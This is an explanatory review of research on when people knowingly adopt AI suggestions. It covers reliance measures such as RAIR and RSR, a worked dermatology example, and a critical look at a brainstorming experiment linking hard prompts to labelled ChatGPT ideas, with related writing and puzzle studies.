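# When people knowingly adopt AI suggestions: task difficulty, reliance and overtrust

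## What it means to rely on an AI knowingly, and how reliance is measured

Reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) refers to whether a person follows, adapts or ignores an AI system's output. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers have studied it in people who are shown AI suggestions while they classify images, answer quiz questions, write essays or brainstorm. Most of this research is about whether people rely on AI too much or too little. A narrower question is whether people who know that a suggestion comes from an AI are more likely to adopt it when the task is hard, and whether doing so is wise.

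A dermatologist is classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and a panel marked "AI" beside each photograph suggests an answer. When a photograph shows an ordinary mole, she hardly glances at the panel. The next shows a lesion she cannot identify, and the panel reads "83% malignant". Does the difficulty of that photograph make her more likely to adopt the AI's answer, and if so, does she realise that she is relying on it? Someone stuck on a difficult brainstorming prompt, with a few labelled AI ideas on the screen, is in a similar position, except that nobody can say afterwards which idea was correct.

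### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is a belief, while reliance is a behaviour. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) follow older research on automation in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They give the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites several studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

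People who say they trust an AI more do tend to follow its advice more, but the relationship is loose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far 223 dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. If people say in a survey that they trust AI more for hard tasks, that is therefore weak evidence that they follow it more on those tasks.

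Overtrust means believing an AI is better at a task than it is. Overreliance means following its output when that output is wrong, or worse than what the person would have produced alone. A hurried doctor with a low opinion of the AI can still accept a bad suggestion, which is overreliance without overtrust. Automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, can lead to overreliance. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it is said to come from a machine rather than from other people, and algorithm aversion means giving the same advice less weight for that reason. Neither is necessarily a mistake, since the machine's advice may deserve more or less weight than other people's.

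Researchers disagree about when following an AI counts as a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two ways to grade reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out right and rejects advice that turns out wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice whenever the AI can be expected to do better than they would. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, but this is the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong. Outcome grading counts that as overreliance, while strategy grading counts it as the sensible choice. Fok and Weld favour strategy grading, and they have the better case when it comes to task difficulty, because a person's own chances of being right drop on hard tasks.

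### What counts as knowing

Knowingly adopting an AI suggestion means using it while aware that it came from an AI. In most experiments, the evidence for this awareness is a label on the screen. The label shows that the information was available, but it doesn't establish that participants were aware of the source when they used the suggestion, that they intended to use it, or that they could report afterwards that they had.

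Studies of writing show that people can knowingly accept an AI's suggestions without realizing how those suggestions influence them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social questions with an AI assistant that offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, yet most were unaware of the slant or its influence on them. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant felt firmly in control. One denied being influenced because they had chosen not to use some of the suggestions. Another saw that the text had moved away from their original stance but was comfortable with this because they could accept or reject each suggestion. The fact that these writers accepted sentences deliberately does not mean they decided to let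 the AI choose their arguments.

Later reports are unreliable for a different reason, which is that people can forget where their ideas came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people produce ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later where each had come from. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than for work done entirely unaided. These people must have known at the time that they were using a chatbot, but many still misremembered the source.

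### What counts as hard

The simplest measure of difficulty is how badly people do on their own. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering by people and AI together, classes a question as hard if average accuracy is below 40% and easy if it is above 70%. It applies these cut-offs to humans and the AI separately, so a question can be hard for people but easy for the AI.

Difficulty can also mean how hard a task feels. Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire, often the NASA-TLX, that asks people to rate the mental effort and other demands of a task they have just finished. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so these ratings may be the only measure of difficulty available.

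Another factor is the time and effort it takes to check whether the AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze. Deciding whether a route to the exit exists can take a long search, but if the AI draws the route, a person can trace it in seconds. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a route drawn to one exit isn't enough to check the answer, because the person still has to find the best routes to the other two.

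These measures disagree on some tasks. Adding a long column of numbers feels laborious even though most people get it right, while most people get a trick question wrong because it feels easy. The effort needed to check an answer can also change while the task stays the same. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave some people a highlighted path through a maze and others a written explanation, which is harder to follow. People overrelied less with the highlighted path, and the difference was almost the same in medium and hard mazes.

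Each kind of difficulty gives a person a different reason to follow the AI. Someone who follows it because they would probably be wrong alone may be delegating sensibly. A person who follows it only when a task feels hard will ignore good advice on a trick question, because the question seems easy. When checking an answer takes a lot of effort, even capable people accept wrong answers along with right ones.

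### One hundred decisions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dermatologist judges 100 photographs, 50 easy and 50 hard. Working alone, she gets 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones right. The AI gets 40 right in each set, and its errors are independent of hers. For each photograph, she records a first answer, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Easy photographs | Final answer right | Hard photographs | Final answer right |
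|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 50 | 44 | 50 | 34 |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for data of this kind. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person accepts correct advice after starting out wrong. She was wrong and the AI was right on 24 photographs, and she switched to the AI's answer on 12 of them, so her RAIR is 50%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person rejects wrong advice after starting out right. She was right and the AI was wrong on 14 photographs, and she kept her answer on 10 of them, so her RSR is 71%. Both measures leave out the 62 photographs on which she and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

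A person who accepts everything scores 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, and a person who ignores everything scores the reverse, so either score alone can make poor reliance look good. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Some participants could see whether the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two readings agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was correct. Seeing agreement still made people follow the advice more, and they became no better at telling good advice from bad.

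The dermatologist's RAIR rises from 0/4 on easy photographs to 12/20 on hard ones, while her RSR drops from 8/9 (89%) to 2/5 (40%). She follows the AI too seldom on the hard photographs, although an experimenter who looked only at her RSR would conclude that difficulty had made her overrely on it. She and the AI disagreed on 25 hard photographs, and the AI was right on 20 of them. If she had followed it every time, she would have got 40 hard photographs right instead of 34.

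On the easy photographs she should keep her own answer, because the AI was right in only 4 of 13 disagreements. If she followed the AI on hard photographs and ignored it on easy ones, she would get 85 answers right, compared with 70 for her alone, 80 for the AI alone and 78 for what she actually did. This is her best policy if difficulty is the only clue she has, but it would give her an RSR of zero on hard photographs, the worst possible score for resisting wrong advice.

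In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with their own answer. They compare this with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. The dermatologist followed the AI in 16 of 38 disagreements (42%), where the rational level is 25 of 38 (66%), so by this definition she underrelies. Guo and colleagues then split the lost score into a part that comes from relying on the AI too much or too little and a part that comes from relying on it in the wrong cases. If all 16 of her switches had been on hard photographs, she could have expected 79.6 correct answers. She falls 7 answers short of 85, losing 5.4 by following the AI too rarely and 1.6 by following it on the wrong photographs.

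All this assumes that the AI stays accurate when the task gets hard. If its accuracy on the hard photographs fell to 40%, she would be right in 15 of the 25 disagreements and the AI in 10, so following it would leave her with fewer correct answers. This is why it is useful to rate difficulty separately for people and for machines. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 18% of the questions were hard for both, and a person who turns to the AI on those gains little.

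People who overrely on an AI may not lose much by it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) presents a computer simulation in which overreliance rose with task difficulty. On hard tasks, agents with a poor AI overrelied more than agents with a good one (0.280 against 0.119), but their regret, a measure of the loss from their errors, was much lower (0.167 against 0.441) because they would also have done badly alone. Simulated agents only follow the rules they are given, so the result illustrates how these measures are calculated but isn't evidence of how people behave.

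### What experiments have measured so far

The study by Küper and colleagues provides real data close to the table's. Each of the 223 dermatologists judged 24 images on a sliding scale, saw advice from an AI described to them as 80% accurate, and could then move the slider, which gave 5,352 decisions in total. RAIR was 10% (139 of 1,384) and RSR was 86% (487 of 569). Accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, while copying the AI every time would have given 79%. On either way of grading, these doctors relied on the AI too little. The low RAIR may be partly due to the scoring, which treated any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a doctor could move towards correct advice without getting credit. The researchers chose at random which images the AI would get wrong, regardless of difficulty, and the published scores do not show whether the doctors deferred more on harder lesions.

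Schemmer and colleagues had people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Without explanations of the AI's advice, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%, which the researchers interpreted as severe underreliance. That interpretation looks too strong, because they chose the 16 reviews so that the AI, which was 86% accurate overall, was right on only half of them. Participants scored about 55% unaided, so ignoring the AI was a reasonable policy on these reviews.

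Some experiments compare assisted with unassisted accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper interprets this difference as a sign of overreliance, but it is weak evidence on its own, since any use of advice helps more when the advice is good. The paper also found that participants shown the AI's answers adopted incorrect ones more often than not, which is better evidence.

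*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and notes that such work often ignores task difficulty, though it does not count how many studies did so. It lists task difficulty among the factors that make reliance less appropriate, citing two studies, but the measures it reviews score outcomes, and the dermatologist's case shows how such a measure can get worse while her decisions improve. The measures also define overreliance differently. The older of the two most common definitions counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the advice. By that definition, the dermatologist would have 10 cases of overreliance instead of 4.

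Nearly all of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and most posed questions with a fixed right answer, which RAIR and RSR require. An essay or a product idea has no correct answer, so researchers measure how similar the person's text is to the AI's. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, did this with 47 people who wrote about a short story. They scored every response against a fixed AI text for the task, including those from people who had not seen it, because two responses to the same story will overlap anyway. They call the incorporation of AI output into a response "adoption" and distinguish it from overreliance. They had checked the AI's suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so a participant who borrowed heavily from them was not necessarily making a mistake.

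## The brainstorming experiment that linked hard prompts to labelled AI ideas

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which 844 volunteers saw creative ideas from ChatGPT and from other people before offering one of their own. When labels showed which ideas came from ChatGPT, the volunteers' own ideas resembled the AI's more for hard prompts than for easy ones. This pattern was much weaker without labels. The researchers took this as a sign that people may knowingly adopt AI ideas when a task is difficult. However, the finding rests on only five prompts, and the researchers call it speculative.

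### What the volunteers did

The prompts came from the Alternate Uses Task, a common test of creativity in which people name an unusual use for an ordinary object. The five objects were a tyre, a shoe, a bottle, a table and a pair of trousers. In each round, a volunteer saw six example ideas for one object, ranked them from most to least creative, and then typed one idea. The researchers added the ranking step to make sure people engaged with the examples.

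The example list had five versions. In the control version, all six ideas came from people. ChatGPT-3.5 supplied two of the six ideas in the low-exposure lists and four in the high-exposure lists, and each of these came in one version that labelled the AI's ideas and one that didn't. Each volunteer could do up to five rounds, with a new object, such as a shoe or a bottle, and a new version of the list each time. People completed about four rounds on average, and the researchers analysed 3,414 responses.

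ChatGPT's answers to the original prompt were about 25 words long, while people's were about five, so readers would have recognised the AI answers by their length even without a label. The researchers therefore told ChatGPT to write answers about as long as people's.

The human examples were the latest answers from other volunteers who had worked on the same object with the same version of the list. The first volunteer in a chain saw ideas from an older dataset, the second saw the first one's answer in place of one of those ideas, and so on. After 20 answers the researchers started a new chain. They ran seven chains for each of the 25 combinations of object and list, which gave about 137 answers per combination. They used chains to imitate culture, where people build on ideas that others have already built on. This design also meant that an idea one volunteer borrowed from ChatGPT could be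 shown to the next as a human idea.

Of the volunteers, 41% came from the newsletter of Creative Mornings, an organisation for creative professionals, and 35% came from the Reddit forum r/InternetIsBeautiful. They were not paid, but the researchers promised to tell them how creative they were compared with other people and with AI. People who take part to find out how creative they are have little reason to copy, so people doing paid work to a deadline might borrow more.

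### How the researchers measured adoption and difficulty

The researchers could not see where an idea came from, so they inferred adoption from the text. They used SBERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of a volunteer's answer *r* and an AI example *a* is the cosine of the angle between their lists, multiplied by 100:

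similarity(*r*, *a*) = 100 × (*r* · *a*) / (|*r*| |*a*|)

Two sentences with the same meaning score close to 100, and unrelated ones score close to zero. A volunteer's adoption score is the highest similarity between their answer and any of the AI examples they saw. The researchers used the highest similarity instead of the average because someone inspired by a list probably draws on a single idea.

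Suppose someone sees four AI ideas for a tyre (a garden planter, a dog bed, a climbing frame and a mirror frame) and writes "herb garden". If its similarities to the four ideas are, say, 60, 15, 12 and 8, the adoption score is the highest of these, 60. The score would be the same if the person had thought of a herb garden before seeing the list. Four AI ideas also offer more chances of a close match than two, so high exposure raises the score even if nobody borrows anything. The researchers therefore did not interpret the overall difference in adoption between high and low exposure.

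The researchers measured difficulty using answers from the control group, which saw six ideas from other people but none from AI. A scoring model rated the originality of each answer from 1 to 5. Organisciak and colleagues had built this model by training GPT-3 on 20,121 answers that people had rated. The researchers averaged the scores for each object and ranked the objects with the lowest averages as the hardest. This ranking shows where people did worst without AI, but it doesn't show how they would do with no ideas to look at, and the researchers didn't ask the volunteers how hard each object felt.

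The researchers chose these five objects because the scoring model was most accurate for them, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.91 with human ratings, not to cover a wide range of difficulty, and the range may have been narrow. In a separate comparison of 1,500 human and 1,500 ChatGPT ideas, average originality was highest for the shoe and lowest for the tyre, a difference of only about 0.3 points. The bottle and the table differed by less than 0.01. If the differences in the control group were similar, 137 answers per object would be too few to rank the middle objects reliably, because the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.09.

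### Five objects and 120 orderings

Ashkinaze and colleagues then averaged the adoption scores for each object and compared the ranking by adoption with the ranking by difficulty. They used the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between an object's two ranks, the formula for *n* objects is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

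which for five objects comes to 1 − Σ*d*²/20. At high exposure, the correlation was 0.8 when the AI ideas had labels and 0.3 when they did not.

The comparison with unlabelled ideas is needed because people's answers could resemble the AI's more for hard objects even if nobody borrowed anything. An object that draws unoriginal answers from people may have only a few obvious uses, and ChatGPT is likely to name some of the same ones. That overlap should appear whether or not the AI ideas are labelled. If the correlation is higher with labels, the label seems to make people borrow more on hard objects.

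With only five objects, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15 (6.7%). If adoption had nothing to do with difficulty, all 120 possible orderings of the objects by adoption would be equally likely. One ordering matches the difficulty ranking exactly and gives a correlation of 1. Four orderings swap a single pair of neighbours and give 0.9, and three swap two separate pairs of neighbours and give 0.8, so 8 of the 120 give 0.8 or more. The 6.7% is a one-sided figure, which is reasonable if the researchers were only looking for a positive correlation. If they would have found a strong negative correlation just as interesting, the figure doubles to 13%.

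Researchers usually look for a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20. With five objects, a correlation must be at least 0.9 to meet that threshold on a one-sided test, and it must be perfect on a two-sided test. The 3,414 responses don't help much, because they make the average for each object more precise without adding more objects.

The gap between 0.8 and 0.3 is even weaker evidence, because chance affects both correlations. A correlation of 0.3 or more occurs in 41 of the 120 possible orderings, so chance could easily produce the unlabelled result. If difficulty were unrelated to adoption in both conditions, and the two orderings were independent, the labelled correlation would exceed the unlabelled one by 0.5 or more in 27% of cases. The orderings probably aren't fully independent, since both involve the same five objects, and that would make large gaps somewhat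 rarer than this rough estimate.

A single object can account for the whole difference. The ranks in this table are invented, but they give exactly the published correlations. A higher adoption rank means more adoption.

| Object, from easiest to hardest | Adoption rank with labels | Squared difference | Adoption rank without labels | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
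| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | | 14 |
| Correlation | | 0.8 | | 0.3 |

Only the fourth object moved, from most adopted to least adopted. The other four are in the same order in both columns. If something about one object, such as an unusually appealing batch of AI ideas in a few chains, changed its rank in one column, the result would look just like an effect of labels on hard tasks.

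The effect may still be real, because errors in ranking the objects tend to hide a real relationship and a test with five objects would miss most effects of moderate size. Using more objects would have helped. The dataset behind the scoring model covers 21, and with all of them a correlation of about 0.37 would have passed the one-in-20 test. A gap between 0.8 and 0.3 would also have been hard to explain by chance. But the scoring model is less accurate for the other 16 objects (for a rope, its correlation with human ratings is only 0.56), so their difficulty ranking would have been less reliable.

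### Labels had the opposite effect on less confident people

Labels had no overall effect on adoption, creativity or the diversity of ideas, but they seemed to matter to people who considered themselves uncreative. Before starting, each volunteer estimated what percentage of other people they were more creative than. The researchers used a statistical model to predict how much the adoption score would rise, for people near the bottom and near the top of this scale, when the list had four AI ideas instead of two.

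| Self-rated creativity | Change in adoption score without labels | Change in adoption score with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile) | +6.0 | −1.7 |
| High (90th percentile) | +5.8 | +7.5 |

For people who rated themselves highly, extra AI ideas raised the score by about the same amount with or without labels. The researchers conclude that these people judge an idea by its content and ignore its source. For people who rated themselves low, extra AI ideas raised the score only when they were unlabelled. The 7.8-point difference between the two cells in that row is statistically significant (p = 0.03). Two extra AI ideas should raise the score a little by chance alone, so the change of −1.7 with labels may mean that these people avoided ideas they knew came from the AI.

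In the high-exposure condition with labels, which produced the correlation of 0.8, volunteers who thought highly of their own creativity had ideas closer to the AI's than other volunteers did. This is hard to reconcile with the result on difficulty. If people turn to labelled AI ideas because they are stuck, the volunteers with the least confidence in their own creativity should have borrowed the most. Ashkinaze and colleagues had suspected they would, since earlier research on automation found that people rely on a system more when they are less confident in themselves.

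The two results can both be true. Self-rated creativity had no significant relationship with how original people's answers were, so it measures confidence more than ability. The difficulty ranking depends entirely on how well people did. Perhaps people borrow ideas when an object leaves them short of their own, while those who feel uncreative in general are wary of being seen to rely on an AI. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

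The result on confidence is not very solid either. The researchers tested four characteristics of the volunteers and kept those that improved their model's fit, which makes a chance pattern more likely. Among people who rated themselves low, the adoption score at high exposure was 4.1 points lower with labels than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the confidence result is based on thousands of individual responses, while the result on difficulty is based on five averages for each condition.

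When exposure to AI ideas was high and the ideas were unlabelled, people who thought AI was less creative than humans borrowed slightly more from it than people who thought it was creative, by 4.7 points. With labels, the two groups did not differ significantly. Sceptics seem willing to use an AI's idea if they like it and don't know where it came from.

### Whether borrowing from the AI was sensible

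The task had no wrong answers, so a volunteer could overrely on the AI only by borrowing an idea worse than their own would have been. In the separate comparison of 3,000 ideas, ChatGPT's scored about 0.6 points higher for originality than people's on the five-point scale, so borrowing looks like a reasonable way to get a higher score. But seeing the AI's ideas did not make volunteers' own answers more original on average, and originality was practically the same in all five conditions (p = 0.97).

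Borrowing could have helped or hurt on the hard objects without that average showing it. The researchers did not report whether people who borrowed on a hard object had better ideas as a result. So even if the link between difficulty and adoption is real, the experiment can't show whether these people were delegating sensibly or overestimating the AI.

High exposure to AI ideas tended to make the volunteers' ideas more varied as a group. When the researchers compared random samples of 50 ideas, the high-exposure samples were more varied than the control samples about 65% of the time. In the control chains, ideas grew more alike as people built on one another's answers, but this convergence disappeared with high exposure to AI ideas. At high exposure, labelled lists also produced at least as much variety as unlabelled ones, although the researchers had considered that labels might make people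 rely too much on the AI and so make their ideas more uniform. This is evidence against mass copying of a few AI ideas, but not against copying in general, because people who copy different ideas can add to the variety.

Other research has found less variety with AI. In the online experiment reported in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), some writers received story ideas from a language model. The ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports later research with similar findings. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that working actively with an AI may narrow people's ideas, while seeing a few AI ideas among human ones may broaden them. If so, people could also borrow ideas differently on hard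 tasks in the two situations. Most people who want help with a hard task ask a chatbot, which is closer to the first situation.

### Did the volunteers knowingly adopt the AI's ideas?

Most people who saw labels probably knew which ideas were the AI's, since they had to rank all six examples before they could answer and would have had trouble missing the labels. But nobody asked them whether they had noticed the labels, used one of the ideas or meant to use it. It would have been easy to ask straight after each round, when people would have had little time to forget.

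The unlabelled lists also don't cleanly show how people borrow ideas without knowing the source. The study description told every volunteer that they would see "ideas from prior participants and even from AI", so someone looking at an unlabelled list could suspect that some of the ideas were ChatGPT's. Someone who had already seen a labelled list might also have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. The experiment therefore compared people who were told exactly which ideas came from an AI with people who could only guess. If knowing the source affects borrowing, this comparison probably understates the effect.

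A person can also know where an idea came from without deciding to adopt it. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe how ChatGPT might suggest a use for a bottle that someone had never considered, which then brings related uses to mind. That person's answer would resemble the AI's and get a high adoption score, but they might feel that they had come up with it themselves, much as the people in *Reactive Writers* felt in control.

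Another problem with the phrase "more likely to adopt" is that the adoption score for an object is an average similarity, not a count of people who took an idea. The score would rise if a few volunteers copied an example almost word for word, and just as much if everyone drifted slightly towards the AI's themes without copying anything. Only the copying closely resembles the deliberate choice that "knowingly adopt" suggests. To tell the two apart, someone would have to look at how the scores are distributed or ask human judges to compare each answer with the examples.

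The researchers made their wording more cautious over time. In the January 2024 abstract, they described participants as "more likely to knowingly adopt AI ideas" on difficult tasks. In the version they presented in August 2025, they wrote only that people "may knowingly adopt AI ideas" on such tasks, and they made the same change to a heading in the discussion. In both versions, they report the same two correlations and warn that five objects are too few for a firm conclusion. The later abstract describes this evidence better, but it keeps the word "knowingly", and a label on a screen cannot establish that participants knew they were adopting AI ideas.

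### Why the researchers take the result seriously

Ashkinaze and colleagues give two reasons to think their result may be more than chance. In an earlier study by Roemmele, seeing AI-written examples affected people's writing on a key measure only when the prompt was difficult. In research on automation, Goddard and colleagues also link difficult tasks to greater reliance on machines. A correlation of 0.8 in the expected direction deserves more attention if difficulty has already had this effect elsewhere.

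This argument is fair, but it supports only part of the claim. Roemmele's result is about seeing AI examples, so it makes it more plausible that people borrow more on hard prompts, but not that they do so because the ideas are labelled as coming from an AI. The experiment's only evidence for the label's role is the gap between 0.8 and 0.3. Someone who already believed that people rely on AI for hard creative tasks could reasonably believe it a little more strongly after this experiment, but has little reason to change their mind about labels.

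The researchers also think the question matters in practice because AI could help people where their own imagination fails, if they turn to it mainly for difficult creative work. They also worry that future language models could get worse by learning from text people produced with AI, since training models on their own output can have that effect.

Besides the number of objects, the researchers list as limitations their use of a single task, one prompt for ChatGPT and a sample of people who were mostly interested in technology or worked in creative fields. They ran the experiment in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, when an "AI" label on a creative idea was still somewhat novel, and they expect people's attitudes to change as AI becomes part of everyday life.

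## Other experiments on machine-generated ideas: hard prompts, labels and memory

Ashkinaze and colleagues support their result by citing an earlier experiment on writing single sentences. In *Inspiration through Observation*, Roemmele (2021) gave 23 paid writers lists of three words and asked them to turn each list into a sentence that would make a reader curious about the rest of the story. Each writer wrote two sentences for each of five lists. The writers then saw the same lists again, this time with five example sentences from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and wrote two more sentences per list.

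Roemmele used another language model to estimate how likely the three words were to appear together in that order. The most likely tenth of the lists counted as easy and the least likely tenth as hard. The easy list "his, body, relax" needs only one more word to become a sentence, while the hard list "peculiar, rob, more" needs several. People wrote more words between the given words on hard lists, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.0 on easy ones. Roemmele did not ask the writers how hard the lists felt.

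### Examples helped on hard prompts, but people didn't borrow more

Sixteen readers then judged the sentences in sets of three: one written before the writer saw the examples, one written after, and one the machine generated. From each set, they picked the sentence that made them most want to read the story.

| Prompt | Chose the sentence from before | Chose the sentence from after | Chose the machine's sentence |
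|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38.4% | 35.4% | 26.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 37.5% | 29.6% |

On hard prompts, readers preferred what people wrote after seeing the examples. On easy prompts, they preferred what people wrote before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all prompts, sentences written before and after seeing the examples did about equally well (35.6% and 36.5%), so the evidence that the examples helped comes from the hard prompts.

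Roemmele also measured how closely each sentence resembled the nearest machine example, much as Ashkinaze and colleagues later did. Sentences resembled the examples slightly more once people had seen them (0.923 against 0.921, where 1 means the same). One writer first used "shoulders", "waves" and "color" in a sentence about diving into the sea, then read a machine sentence about hair and wrote about a new haircut with bright pink waves. The resemblance was no greater for hard prompts than for easy ones, so there is no sign that difficulty changed how much people took from the examples, although it did change how much they benefited from them.

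That makes the experiment weak support for the claim that people adopt more AI ideas when a task is hard. If people borrow about as much on easy prompts, where the examples don't help, as on hard ones, where they do, the concern is instead that they don't borrow more when it helps.

Both parts of this result are uncertain. Roemmele reports the gain on hard prompts as statistically significant, but used a test meant for two separate samples, when the two human sentences competed for the same votes (about 336 against 295). A test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.10, and it still treats the 896 votes as independent, although they concern only 112 sentences of each kind. Practice could also explain some of the gain, because there was no group that wrote twice without seeing examples. The borrowing scale could easily miss a difference between easy and hard prompts, because nearly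 everything scores about 0.92 on it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about *knowing* adoption. The screen labelled the machine's sentences only as "Examples", and Roemmele's account of the instructions doesn't mention telling the writers where the sentences came from.

### Students used less AI text in more complex assignments

Welzel and Vincent, whose writing experiment appeared earlier, cite a study that seems to contradict the idea that people rely on AI when work gets hard. In *The Role of Task Complexity in Reducing AI Plagiarism*, Toker and Akgun (2024) analysed three assignments on data privacy completed by 123 information systems students at a private university in Turkey. In the first, students explained terms such as "cookies" and listed the requirements of the European Union's privacy law. In the second, they advised an imaginary company on its privacy policies.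 In the third, they checked a company's privacy notice against 14 legal requirements and suggested improvements.

The researchers balanced the groups for experience and randomly assigned the students to work with ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no aid. They supervised the sessions in a computer lab. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, then estimated what percentage of each submission AI had written.

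| Assignment | ChatGPT group | Google group | Textbook group | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recall and explain | 71.9% | 11.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2. Apply | 64.9% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 0% |
| 3. Evaluate and propose | 26.7% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 0% |

The students in the first column knew they were using AI because they typed the questions into ChatGPT themselves. Their share of AI text fell by 45 percentage points between the first assignment and the third.

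The detector is unreliable, since it flagged text from students who had no access to ChatGPT. Toker and Akgun argue that this matters little because they compare the same students across assignments. That would be true if the detector made the same number of mistakes on every assignment, but in the Google group its figure ranged from 2.3% to 21.6%. Still, errors of that size can't explain a 45-point drop. After subtracting the Google group's figures, the ChatGPT group's still fall steeply, from 61% to 43% to 24%.

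The fall is real, but complexity may not have caused it. Every student did the assignments in the same order, with a lecture before each, so anything that changed over the weeks could have contributed. Students also copied less from other sources as the assignments went on. The share of text matching existing documents fell from 49% to 17% in the textbook group and from 51% to 26% in the Google group. No textbook contains a finished review of a particular company's privacy notice, so students had less to copy whatever tool they used.

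ChatGPT probably also had less to offer on the third assignment. The students used ChatGPT-3.5, and some found it less effective for the more demanding work. If it was, they were right to use less of its text. A current model could review a privacy notice against a list of requirements far better, so the same assignment might produce the opposite pattern today.

Toker and Akgun's measure of complexity also differs from the difficulty in the brainstorming experiment. They classified the assignments with Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank mental operations from remembering up to creating, and two outside experts agreed with their classification. They did not measure how well students did on each assignment. The detector could also only find AI-generated text, so a student who asked ChatGPT which requirements the notice failed, and then wrote up the answer in their own words, would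 have scored close to zero on the detector despite relying heavily on ChatGPT.

Students seem to paste in less AI text when that text doesn't do what the task requires. This reading fits the study's data better than Welzel and Vincent's broader one, that demanding tasks reduce reliance on AI. It is also compatible with people turning to AI for tasks that are hard for them but easy for the machine.

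### Word puzzles with advice from an "algorithm"

Neither of these studies varied what people were told about the source. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, varied both the source and the difficulty, so their experiment is the closest match to the brainstorming result. They recruited people online to solve 18 puzzles from the Remote Associates Test, in which a person sees three words and must find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "base", "room" and "bowling", the answer is "ball". The puzzles were classed as medium, hard or very hard based on how long other people had taken to solve them.

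Each person made a guess, received advice and then answered again. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an algorithm trained on similar puzzles, and the other that it was the consensus of other people. They had actually prepared the advice themselves, without an algorithm, and half of it was wrong. Each wrong answer fitted only two of the puzzle's three words. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", for example, the wrong advice was "hair" and the right answer was "bow". Anyone who checked the suggestion against all three words could catch the mistake in seconds.

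People in the "algorithm" group changed their answer 31% of the time, and people in the "crowd" group 18%. The "algorithm" group's final answers were right less often, 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the "crowd" group. Bogert and colleagues interpret this as automation bias.

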